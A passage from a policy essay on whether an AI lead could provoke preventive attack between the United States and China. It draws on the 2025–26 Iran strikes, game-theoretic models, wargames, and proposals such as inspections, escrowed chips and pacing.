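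The results of the strikes are mixed as well. According to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026), they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating. Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) puts the stockpile at 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent, which could be enough for ten bombs if Iran decided to make them. The IAEA also does not know the exact location of another enrichment plant that Iran disclosed just before the June attacks.

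In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran has since told the IAEA that it can't discuss monitoring while under military threat. Stephen N R reports in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* that Iran has raised the prospect of enriching uranium to 90 percent. Since June 2025, the IAEA has inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

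Iran and its opponents now have a commitment problem in both directions. Iran would be easier to attack if inspectors revealed where its uranium was, and nobody can guarantee that the United States and Israel would not use the information. The attackers can't be sure that Iran isn't building a bomb. The strikes destroyed much of Iran's capacity but also reduced what outsiders can see, which makes mistaken attacks more likely in Debs and Monteiro's model.

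A rival that bombed a data center would face a harder version of this problem. It could count the ruined buildings in satellite pictures, but a trained AI model is a file, which is much easier to copy and move than uranium is to hide.

### How far the comparison reaches

These cases differ from a Chinese attack on American AI in ways that matter a great deal.

| Case | Position of the actual or possible attacker | Did the target have nuclear weapons? | Outcome |
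|---|---|---|---|
| Japan and the United States, 1941 | Weaker and falling further behind | No | Attack, then defeat |
| Soviet Union and the United States, 1945–49 | Behind in nuclear weapons | Yes | No attack |
| United States and China, early 1960s | Far stronger | No | No attack |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Far stronger | Yes, a few | No attack |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Stronger in the air | No | Attack |
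| United States and Iraq, 2003 | Far stronger | No | Invasion |
| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025 | Stronger | No | Attack |

Japan is the only state in the table that attacked a stronger opponent, and no state in it attacked one with nuclear weapons. Weaker states have occasionally planned or attempted such attacks. Fuhrmann notes that Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967, and that Iraq fired Scud missiles at it during the 1991 Gulf War, when Israel already had nuclear weapons. The missiles missed by a wide margin. Iraq was already losing a war, so its attack is poor evidence that a state at peace would take the same risk.

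These cases are also a poor guide to covert sabotage, which historians find harder to count. The Stuxnet attack, for example, was preventive but did not lead to war. A dataset of bombings therefore probably understates how often states act preventively, particularly in ways that a cautious rival in AI might prefer.

Most of these attackers were stronger states trying to stop a weaker one from catching up, which is the leader's position in an AI race.

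### The leader's own motive to strike

A state that expects to lose its AI lead may attack to keep it. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) compares this danger with the risk of an attack by a state that is behind. RAND later published the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

The study focuses on four variables, which Clark quotes in *Import AI 430*: the kind of power shift a state expects, how well different preventive strategies would work, what the state would lose by using them, and how inevitable conflict with the other side seems. Conflict here includes both war and excessive demands that the other side might make once it was stronger.

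Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. The risk is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Leaders who expect AGI to spread slowly through the economy and the armed forces have less reason to attack, because they can expect to catch up.

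The four variables suggest why a leader might be readier to strike than its rival.

| Variable | Rival trying to prevent a monopoly | Leader trying to preserve one |
|---|---|---|
| Expected power shift | Has to predict what AGI will do | Has seen what its own AGI can do |
| Effectiveness | Has weaker AI and may lack good targets | May have better cyberweapons and intelligence |
| Cost | Faces retaliation from a stronger state | Faces retaliation from a weaker state, possibly with nuclear weapons |
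| Inevitability of conflict | Fears what the leader will do with its power | Fears revenge, or a rival that rejects its dominance |

The simplified example gives another reason. Suppose the leader now has a 0.8 chance of winning a war, but the rival will soon catch up and reduce that chance to 0.5. Attacking now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 to the leader. If the leader keeps the peace, the rival can concede at most the whole of the present, so peace is worth at most 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the leader attacks.

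The leader would attack to prevent any shift greater than about 0.13, while the rival in the original example would attack only to prevent one greater than about 0.17. The thresholds differ because a leader with an even share of the prize can offer up to 0.5 of the present prize to avoid war, while a rival that holds only 0.2 can offer no more than that. This assumes that war harms both sides equally and settles the dispute permanently, but a rival with a secure nuclear arsenal could make war far more destructive.

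The unneeded lead therefore gives the rival a reason to attack while the leader is pulling ahead, and gives the leader a reason to attack once it fears that the rival is catching up. Under a working cap, neither side would have a monopoly to defend. A leader that had to race would face the same temptation to attack, so that temptation counts against racing only if the leader could have avoided the race.

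The rival may also foresee this second danger. Suppose the leader's chance of winning will rise only to 0.65. The rival gets 4.15 from peace and 4 from attacking, so it waits. But if it sees more than a 15 percent chance that the leader will later start a war that lowers its payoff by 1, attacking now is better. A leader whose officials talk about stopping others from reaching AGI could therefore provoke an attack that its lead alone would not have caused.

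American policy experts have begun to discuss such an intervention. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends that policymakers hold an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop Chinese AI development. Holding an exercise does not mean planning to intervene, and the same list of recommendations includes diplomatic channels with China. Intervention could also mean tighter export controls instead of force, but Chinese officials who read the recommendation would have to consider that it might mean force.

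The finding about monopolies is comparative, so it does not establish how likely a leader is to attack. It also depends on what governments come to believe about AGI. Clark points out that advisers who teach governments how powerful AI may become could make them more careful, but also more willing to use force.

### One analyst's probabilities

Delaney is unusual in estimating the probability that China would sabotage American AI. The estimates are one analyst's opinions, and Delaney uses them to assess MAIM, the idea that threats of sabotage will stop states from racing to superintelligence.

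Delaney estimates about a 70 percent chance that China will expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would lose power or China would no longer be a great power. If China does expect this, Delaney sees about a 60 percent chance that it will take actions that delay American AI by at least six months. These could range from cyberattacks to nuclear strikes, with the milder ones much more likely. If both claims hold, Delaney estimates about a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

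Multiplying the three numbers gives about 25 percent, which is Delaney's probability that MAIM will accurately describe events, with threats or attacks slowing AI by six months or more. This is different from the probability of an attack. The product of the first two numbers is more useful for judging whether a lead could provoke preventive action.

| Outcome on Delaney's numbers | Calculation | Probability |
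|---|---|---|
| China expects disempowerment and delays American AI by at least six months | 0.7 × 0.6 | 42% |
| China does this and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |
| China does this and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |

The 17 percent covers the most dangerous outcomes, though the United States could refuse to back down without starting a major war. The table also leaves out attacks that fail or cause only a short delay. Most cyber sabotage would probably delay a large project by less than six months, so Delaney's numbers imply that the chance of some attempt is higher than 42 percent.

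Small disagreements about each step change the result a great deal. Lowering every estimate by 20 percentage points would reduce the result from 25 percent to 8 percent, while raising them all by 20 points would increase it to 58 percent. Delaney assumes that the United States is seeking superintelligence, so the figures do not describe the risk under mutual restraint and can't be used to calculate how much of the danger the United States would avoid by accepting limits.

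The 60 percent estimate for effective Chinese action looks high compared with the historical record, in which governments often considered attacks but seldom carried them out. Delaney acknowledges that China might find it psychologically and institutionally difficult to begin such action. China's long-range missiles are another problem, because the United States might not be able to tell whether they carried nuclear warheads. But the estimate assumes that China already expects disempowerment, a more serious threat than Kennedy faced from a Chinese bomb, and it includes forms of sabotage unavailable in the 1960s. Delaney also thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

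Other experts disagree widely. Among writers on preventive conflict over AI, Patell and Guest place Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high extreme and a group of RAND researchers, including Burdette, at the low extreme. Part of this disagreement is about what to count. A government that considers full-scale war far too dangerous could still secretly damage a rival's data centers, so a low estimate for war is compatible with a much higher one for sabotage.

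### What players do in simulations

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and companies competing over advanced AI. The game's developers found that governments that see themselves as falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. They say this concern has grown over time.

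The pattern comes from 43 sessions over four years, so it does not reflect just one unusual group of players. But the players know from the start that transformative AI may arrive, while real officials might still doubt this when the time came to act. The game is therefore more informative about rivals who are already worried than about those who are unconvinced.

RAND has run exercises in which participants advise a simulated US national security adviser during a crisis over AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one in which participants gave more aggressive advice because they believed in a first-mover advantage. This agrees with Burdette and Demelash's view that the danger depends on what leaders expect AGI to do. It also suggests that the same belief could push a leader toward racing and a rival toward attacking.

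Force is probably more common in games than it would be in real crises, because players do not lose their cities if they misjudge an opponent, and they have a few hours to reach an ending that might take years in a real crisis. The games are therefore more useful for learning which beliefs lead people to recommend force than for estimating how often governments would use it.

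## Promises not to build and promises not to exploit a lead

A leader that wants to give its rival less reason to attack can promise not to build, as under mutual restraint, or it can build freely and promise not to exploit its lead. It could make either promise sincerely, but the rival would have a much better chance of responding if the leader broke a promise not to build than if it broke a promise not to exploit its lead.

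| | Promise not to build | Promise not to exploit a lead |
|---|---|---|
| How a state breaks it | It trains AI in secret | It uses finished AI for threats or attacks |
| Likely warning | Months, while it gathers chips and trains models | Days or none |
| What the other side can do | Resume building, impose sanctions or sabotage the project | Little, if the leader has a decisive strategic advantage |
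| What the other side has to judge | Chips, data centers and training runs | Intentions, including those of future governments |

Suppose a secret project would need twelve months to give a cheater a dangerous advantage, and inspectors would probably find it within four. The other side would then have about eight months to respond. But if both sides had stopped just short of the dangerous level, a cheater might cross it in six weeks, and the inspectors would be too late. A lower cap leaves more time to respond but gives up more of AI's benefits. Better algorithms let a cheater do more with the same chips, so both sides would have to keep lowering a cap on computing power to preserve that margin.

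### What inspectors reveal

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states seldom agree to limit arms, a puzzle much like that of why they go to war. Building weapons is expensive, so two states should be able to agree on the terms they would have reached by arming and save the money. Coe and Vaynman argue that states can do this without trusting each other if they let in inspectors and the inspections are thorough enough, so fear of secret cheating, the common explanation, is not sufficient.

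Inspectors who visit a military base to look for banned weapons also learn how to attack the base. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal. Suppose cheating stops being worthwhile once inspectors would catch 70 percent of secret projects. If any inspection good enough to catch more than 50 percent would also expose the inspected state to attack, no deal is possible. If a less revealing method raised that limit to 80 percent, inspections that catch between 70 and 80 percent would work.

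Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing of military value, a deal would always be possible, even if a cheater could quickly gain a decisive new weapon. With perfect inspections, the other side would notice cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal. This is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence is too valuable for any treaty to survive. But it assumes that signing the treaty doesn't slow the response, and a state that had closed its own AI program would need time to restart it.

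Historical cases suggest the problem is common. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it still had weapons to hide. The obstruction kept other countries suspicious and contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, while France would not accept arms limits without them. The most successful agreements of the period covered only large warships, which spies could count without inspectors.

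The United States and the Soviet Union likewise mostly limited weapons that each could monitor on its own. They accepted inspections in the few cases where both thought inspections posed little risk to their secrets, as in the 1987 treaty banning their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. An earlier round of talks on those missiles had failed when that risk seemed greater.

Some parts of AI would be easier to limit by agreement than others. Other states can find and count huge data centers, as they can battleships. The software inside is more like a cyberweapon, and Coe and Vaynman expect cyberweapons to be harder to limit because they look so much like civilian technology. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where effective monitoring would expose both military and economic secrets. They propose that leading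 states and companies form a cartel to make military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI, for example through special hardware or watermarks. This might help with drones, but a civilian system that can invent new weapons would be dangerous even without a military label.

The two countries would also have different things to hide. Inspections should threaten the United States less in one respect, because private companies own most of its data centers and journalists already report extensively on them. But those companies keep valuable algorithms and trained models in the same buildings. China's government would have more reason to worry that inspectors might learn about its armed forces or internal security. Limits on the number of chips, the electricity supply and the construction of large sites would expose fewer secrets than limits on what each model can do, but they would miss a cheater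 that made a breakthrough with few chips.

### When a cap causes alarm

A suspected violation could provoke preventive action even if both sides were keeping their word. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitors can miss a secret project but never report one that doesn't exist. Real inspectors would sometimes raise false alarms, perhaps because a company had mislabeled a shipment of chips.

Suppose the rival starts with a 5 percent suspicion that the leader is cheating. An inspection raises an alarm 90 percent of the time if the leader is cheating and 5 percent of the time if it isn't. After one alarm, the rival's estimate rises to about 49 percent, above the 40 percent threshold for attack in the earlier example. If a second, independent inspection finds nothing, the estimate falls to about 9 percent. If that inspection also raises an alarm, the estimate rises to 94 percent.

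A safe treaty therefore needs fast follow-up visits, a cap low enough that the rival can wait for the results, and a way for the accused government to explain itself. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September might eventually be used for such explanations. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the two governments will also speed up work on military crisis communications. Both channels would be useful during a false alarm, but the rival can't tell an honest explanation from a lie unless it can check it.

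### Why a non-exploitation promise is hard to believe

Patell and Guest identify two reasons for a rival to doubt a leader's promise not to exploit its lead. One is the power shift problem, in which a penalty that would deter the leader today may do little to deter it once AI has made it much stronger and richer. A fine of $100 billion is enormous now but might be trivial to a government whose economy had grown twentyfold.

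The type shift problem, which Jervis raised, is that the leader's intentions may change. In game theory, a player's type is its hidden preferences, which standard models assume stay fixed. Patell and Guest add that officials in other countries may assume the worst because nobody has experienced a government with such overwhelming power.

A government can try to show its intentions by accepting a loss, which is known as a costly signal. Patell and Guest adapt four kinds, which differ in when the leading government bears the loss and whether the loss depends on what it does later.

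| Signal | When the leader pays | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money for research on AI that respects other countries' sovereignty |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Yearly funding for the same research |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the payment by keeping the promise | Assets that a third party holds |

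### The game between leader and rival

Patell and Guest's game has two players and three stages. At the start, chance makes the leader either benign or aggressive. Only the leader knows which, but the rival knows the probability of each. The leader then chooses how large a signal to send. In the second stage, the rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If it attacks, the game ends and each side loses *c*. If it waits, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage in the third stage and decides whether to exploit it.

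An aggressive leader gains *V*<sub>D</sub> from exploiting its advantage, while a benign leader gains nothing. The rival loses *V*<sub>B</sub> if it is exploited, which is greater than *c*, so it would rather fight now than be exploited later. If the leader doesn't exploit its advantage, both sides get 0. A leader that has committed not to exploit its advantage incurs a penalty *m* only if it breaks that commitment.

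Both kinds of leader can make the promise and keep it only if *m*, the penalty for breaking it, is at least as large as *V*<sub>D</sub>. If the penalty is smaller, an aggressive leader promises peace, waits until it is strong and then breaks its promise. The rival learns nothing from such a promise because every leader has reason to make it.

Suppose each side loses 4 in a war, the rival loses 10 if the leader exploits its lead, and an aggressive leader gains 12 from dominance. If breaking the promise carries a penalty of 5, the aggressive leader still gains 7 from exploitation. A rival that sees a 50 percent chance of facing such a leader expects to lose 5 by waiting, which is more than it would lose in a war, so it attacks despite the promise. If the penalty is 12 or more, the leader gains nothing from exploitation and the rival can safely wait.

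Sunk costs work much worse. If refusing to bear the cost would lead to an attack, a benign leader would accept a cost of up to 4 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would accept up to 16, because it would avoid the same war and also gain 12 from dominance. Any cost too high for the aggressive leader would therefore also be too high for the benign one. Installment costs fail for the same reason. The aggressive leader has more to gain from appearing peaceful, which reverses the usual lesson that a costly signal shows sincerity.

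For the promise to reveal which kind of leader the rival faces, Patell and Guest have to add the assumption that an aggressive leader might fear that leaving its lead unused will let the rival catch up, with an expected loss of *r*. Only a benign leader makes the promise if *r* is at least *c* and *m* is at least *V*<sub>D</sub> + *c*. These conditions mean that an aggressive leader prefers an early war both to leaving its lead unused and to exploiting it and incurring the penalty.

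| Penalty *m* | Loss from leaving the lead unused, *r* | War now | Promise, then exploit | Promise and keep it | What the aggressive leader does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | −4 | 7 | 0 | Promises, then exploits |
| 15 | 0 | −4 | −3 | 0 | Keeps the promise |
| 17 | 3 | −4 | −5 | −3 | Keeps the promise |
| 17 | 6 | −4 | −5 | −6 | Refuses to promise and accepts war |

In the last row, the promise reveals the leader's type, but this isn't the safest outcome, because the rival attacks a leader that refuses to promise. A rival that wants to avoid war should care more about whether the penalty is large enough than about whether the promise reveals the leader's type.

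Reducible costs have the same basic effect as tied hands. A leader that deposits at least 12 and gets it back only by keeping its promise has no reason to exploit its advantage. The practical difference is that a deposit of money or chips doesn't depend on voters or foreign governments caring whether the leader breaks its word.

Patell and Guest then allow the leader's type to change. If a benign leader has a probability *p* of becoming aggressive before the last stage, the rival waits only if *p* is no more than *c*/*V*<sub>B</sub>, which is 4/10, or 40 percent, in the example. If a benign government has a 10 percent chance each year of giving way to an aggressive one, the chance that this happens within five years is 41 percent, so the rival would attack even if it were certain that the present government was peaceful. This assumes that the penalty wouldn't stop the successor. A penalty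 large enough to deter the most aggressive plausible successor would solve both problems, but it would also be the hardest for the leader to accept.

### Survival is not the only thing at stake

In the game, the rival loses nothing if the leader keeps its promise. In Fearon's model, however, a rival may attack even if it expects only worse terms later, not destruction.

Patell and Guest deliberately limit the promise to survival and want to prevent other countries from using American reassurance to make unreasonable demands. The narrow scope makes the promise easier for the United States to accept. The promise could remove the rival's worst fear, which may matter most when an attack would risk nuclear war. It would do less to reassure a rival that mainly fears having to accept worse terms. A wider promise to share power fairly would address that fear, but the two sides would have to agree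 on what counts as fair in hundreds of future disputes.

### Practical measures

Some of the measures Patell and Guest propose would be possible now. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how a developer wants its AI to behave. Developers can train models to follow these documents, and the government could make changes to them public and slow. But users often find ways around such training, and anyone with a copy of the model can remove its refusals cheaply. To be reassured, a foreign government would also have to believe that the same rules applied to secret military systems.

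A stronger version of the promise would make exploiting a lead impossible, not just disadvantageous. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. For example, every advanced American model might be unable to design new weapons, or might refuse to design them for anyone. The guarantee would have to cover each model's successors and the inventions that models help people make, since the leading country could use a new material or rocket engine without asking the AI again. It might therefore block much useful science.

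The rival would also need proof that no unknown systems existed, which might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States. Verifying a cap would require much the same access. A leader that rejects a cap to keep foreigners out of its data centers therefore can't avoid inspections by promising not to exploit its lead, because it would still have to let the rival check its hardware and its models' behavior.

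Patell and Guest also suggest giving Congress more control over the use of force. Presidents have ordered limited strikes without its approval, and the Obama administration argued that its 2011 air campaign in Libya did not amount to "hostilities," which the law limits to 60 days without such approval. The Trump administration took a similar position on the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear program. A law requiring consultation before any first strike would make a broken promise more visible and embarrassing.

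Depending on its wording, such a law might not cover an attack by AI-controlled weapons. A 2014 bill defined significant armed conflict as combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an attack by these weapons might involve no soldiers and end in an afternoon. Presidents can also delay telling most of Congress about covert action, sometimes indefinitely. Closing these gaps would somewhat reassure a rival, but a Chinese official who had watched the strikes on Iran might doubt that Congress would stop a president in time. New rules for secret AI weapons could even increase the rival's fear by suggesting that the weapons were nearly ready.

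Appointing officials with a record of respecting sovereignty would be easier, but the next president could replace them. Regular diplomacy has a similar weakness, since private assurances are easy to give. But because diplomacy is ongoing, the rival gets some warning that intentions have changed if meetings become colder or officials stop repeating an assurance. The leader may also learn that its promises aren't reassuring the rival before the rival acts.

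### Chips held abroad

Escrow would make a promise not to exploit a lead more credible. The United States would place valuable assets with an independent third party and lose them if it broke its word. Patell and Guest's most promising version uses AI chips. The chips would sit in a country that Washington doesn't control, which could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked its rival. American companies could still use the chips remotely, so the United States could leave them there permanently.

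This solves a problem with ordinary deposits, which the leader would eventually want back. If it got its money back after ten years, it could then break the promise. A temporary deposit might still help if the rival used those ten years to catch up.

The size of the deposit is harder to settle. In the worked example, it has to be worth at least 12. If economic growth raised the value of dominance to 120, a deposit still worth 12 would cover only a tenth of that. Chips would probably lose value as better ones appeared, so the leader would have to keep adding to the deposit. Patell and Guest mention prized historical artifacts as an asset that AI couldn't make more plentiful, but a government seems unlikely to give up world domination to recover them.

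An aggressive leader might also take the chips back by force. It would have to attack the host country and the rival at the same time, before the host could destroy the chips. That is harder than attacking the rival alone, but perhaps not for a state with a decisive strategic advantage. Keeping chips abroad is also risky for the leader, because they can be exposed to attack, as Iran's strikes on data centers in the Gulf show. A rival might attack or pressure the host without waiting for the leader to break its promise.

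Two other ideas are more speculative. Active shields are weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks, or that stop working when they cross a border. Automatic degradation would lock or destroy some of the leader's own assets if sensors detected that it had struck first. The 2015 Iran deal is a loose precedent, because UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Either mechanism could be disastrous if someone fooled its sensors. A rival might block an active shield before attacking, or fake evidence of an American strike to disable American forces. Patell and Guest acknowledge that the United States is very unlikely to accept such measures today.

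### When partial reassurance is enough

The case for a promise not to exploit a lead is much stronger if the rival is unsure what AI will make possible. Suppose the rival sees an 80 percent chance that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, an 80 percent chance that the leader will gain one if so, and a 70 percent chance that the leader would then threaten the rival's survival. The combined chance of such a threat is about 45 percent, so the rival attacks if its threshold is 40 percent. If new laws and diplomacy lower the 70 percent estimate to 60 percent, the combined chance falls to about 38 percent and the rival waits.

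Patell and Guest are right that measures which would fail against a certain threat may still prevent a war. The same reasoning shows how reassurance could stop being enough. If better AI raised the first two estimates to 95 percent each, the total would be 54 percent with the last still at 60. To bring the total down to about 40 percent, the leader would have to lower the last estimate to about 44 percent, just when its greater power gave the rival more reason to doubt its intentions. A cap instead limits the chance that the leader gains the advantage at all.

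Some Americans may see any reassurance as a concession to an adversary. Patell and Guest answer that the United States would offer it for its own safety, just as it sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a war. Their argument is persuasive if the risk of preventive attack is substantial. It also supports restraint, since a leading country that doesn't want to dominate gives up less by not acquiring the power to do so.

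### Lowering the danger after a race has begun

A leader that has already pulled ahead can still make the power shift smaller or slower by sharing some of its models or letting the rival buy more chips. Karl Mueller's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues includes technology sharing among the rewards that might make waiting more attractive than attacking. The rival wouldn't have to trust the leader's intentions if it had similar power. But the leader would give up much of what it raced for, and both states could still lose control of their AI or fear a sudden breakthrough by the other. Terrorists could also benefit if someone leaked the shared models.

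Under Mazarr's proposed strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States would pledge not to attack China's AI projects and would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that looked like attempts to subjugate others. It would also watch foreign AI progress closely, cooperate against shared dangers such as biological terrorism, and keep up in AI so that it never became desperate itself. The strategy relies on AI progress being gradual, as Mazarr expects. He notes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts don't currently see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching, but he accepts that this could change if one clear threshold appeared.

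RAND's AGI Rideout strategy, by Frelinger and Mueller, draws on the changes that stabilized the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. To keep its options open, the United States would prepare to withstand AI-driven attacks and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, whichever country was ahead in AI.

Frelinger and Mueller write for the United States, but their approach might prevent more wars if the weaker state adopted it. A rival that can hide its missile launchers, isolate its command networks and keep its power grid running has less to fear from a leader's AI. In the simplified example, such countermeasures could make peace better for the rival than attacking, just as racing to narrow the lead could. A leader that wants to avoid preventive attack might therefore benefit from tolerating, or even encouraging, its rival's defensive measures. The same measures are less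 reassuring when the leader takes them, because hardening its data centers can shorten the time in which the rival could attack successfully. Resilience also offers little protection from a superintelligence that finds unexpected weaknesses.

### Whether pacing would reassure a rival

Slowing AI development makes a power shift more gradual. It can also narrow the gap between the United States and China, which is now about 8 points on Epoch AI's index. If both countries advanced half as fast and China stayed seven months behind, the gap would fall to about 4 points. But if export controls doubled China's delay to fourteen months, the gap would return to about 8 points.

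Amodei's pacing plan would keep the controls on chips, so it sends Beijing a mixed message. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* that he wrote that global pacing would need China's cooperation, but also that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". Stan reports that Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed to the call for both cooperation and chip controls and accused Amodei of openly trying to widen the American lead. A Chinese researcher argued that if AI really decides national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". A military planner could take that as a reason to put the company's data centers on a target list.

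Anthropic, Amodei's company, has made the competitive aim more explicit, arguing that democracies must lead in AI and that the task now is largely to avoid squandering America's advantage. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues respond to calls for pacing with proposals that would extend the American lead to gain time and bargaining leverage. A rival that fears losing control of AI might welcome the extra time if the leader used it for safety, but one that fears domination would see the leverage as the threat.

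Pacing would do more to reassure Beijing if it led to equal limits that both sides could check. The Institute for Progress, where Fist and Khan work, counts more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies who asked the US government in July to build the capacity for international pacing. The institute recommends using the new dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare verification measures. This wouldn't commit either government to a cap, but they could agree on one sooner if they became more worried.

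The outside evaluators that Amodei wants inside AI companies could help with those preparations. China would have little reason to rely on evaluators whom American companies had invited and could restrict. But their work could still show how much an outsider needs to see to confirm that a company is keeping to a limit, and whether companies can allow that without giving away their models and methods. If they can, Coe and Vaynman's objection to inspections would be much weaker for AI.
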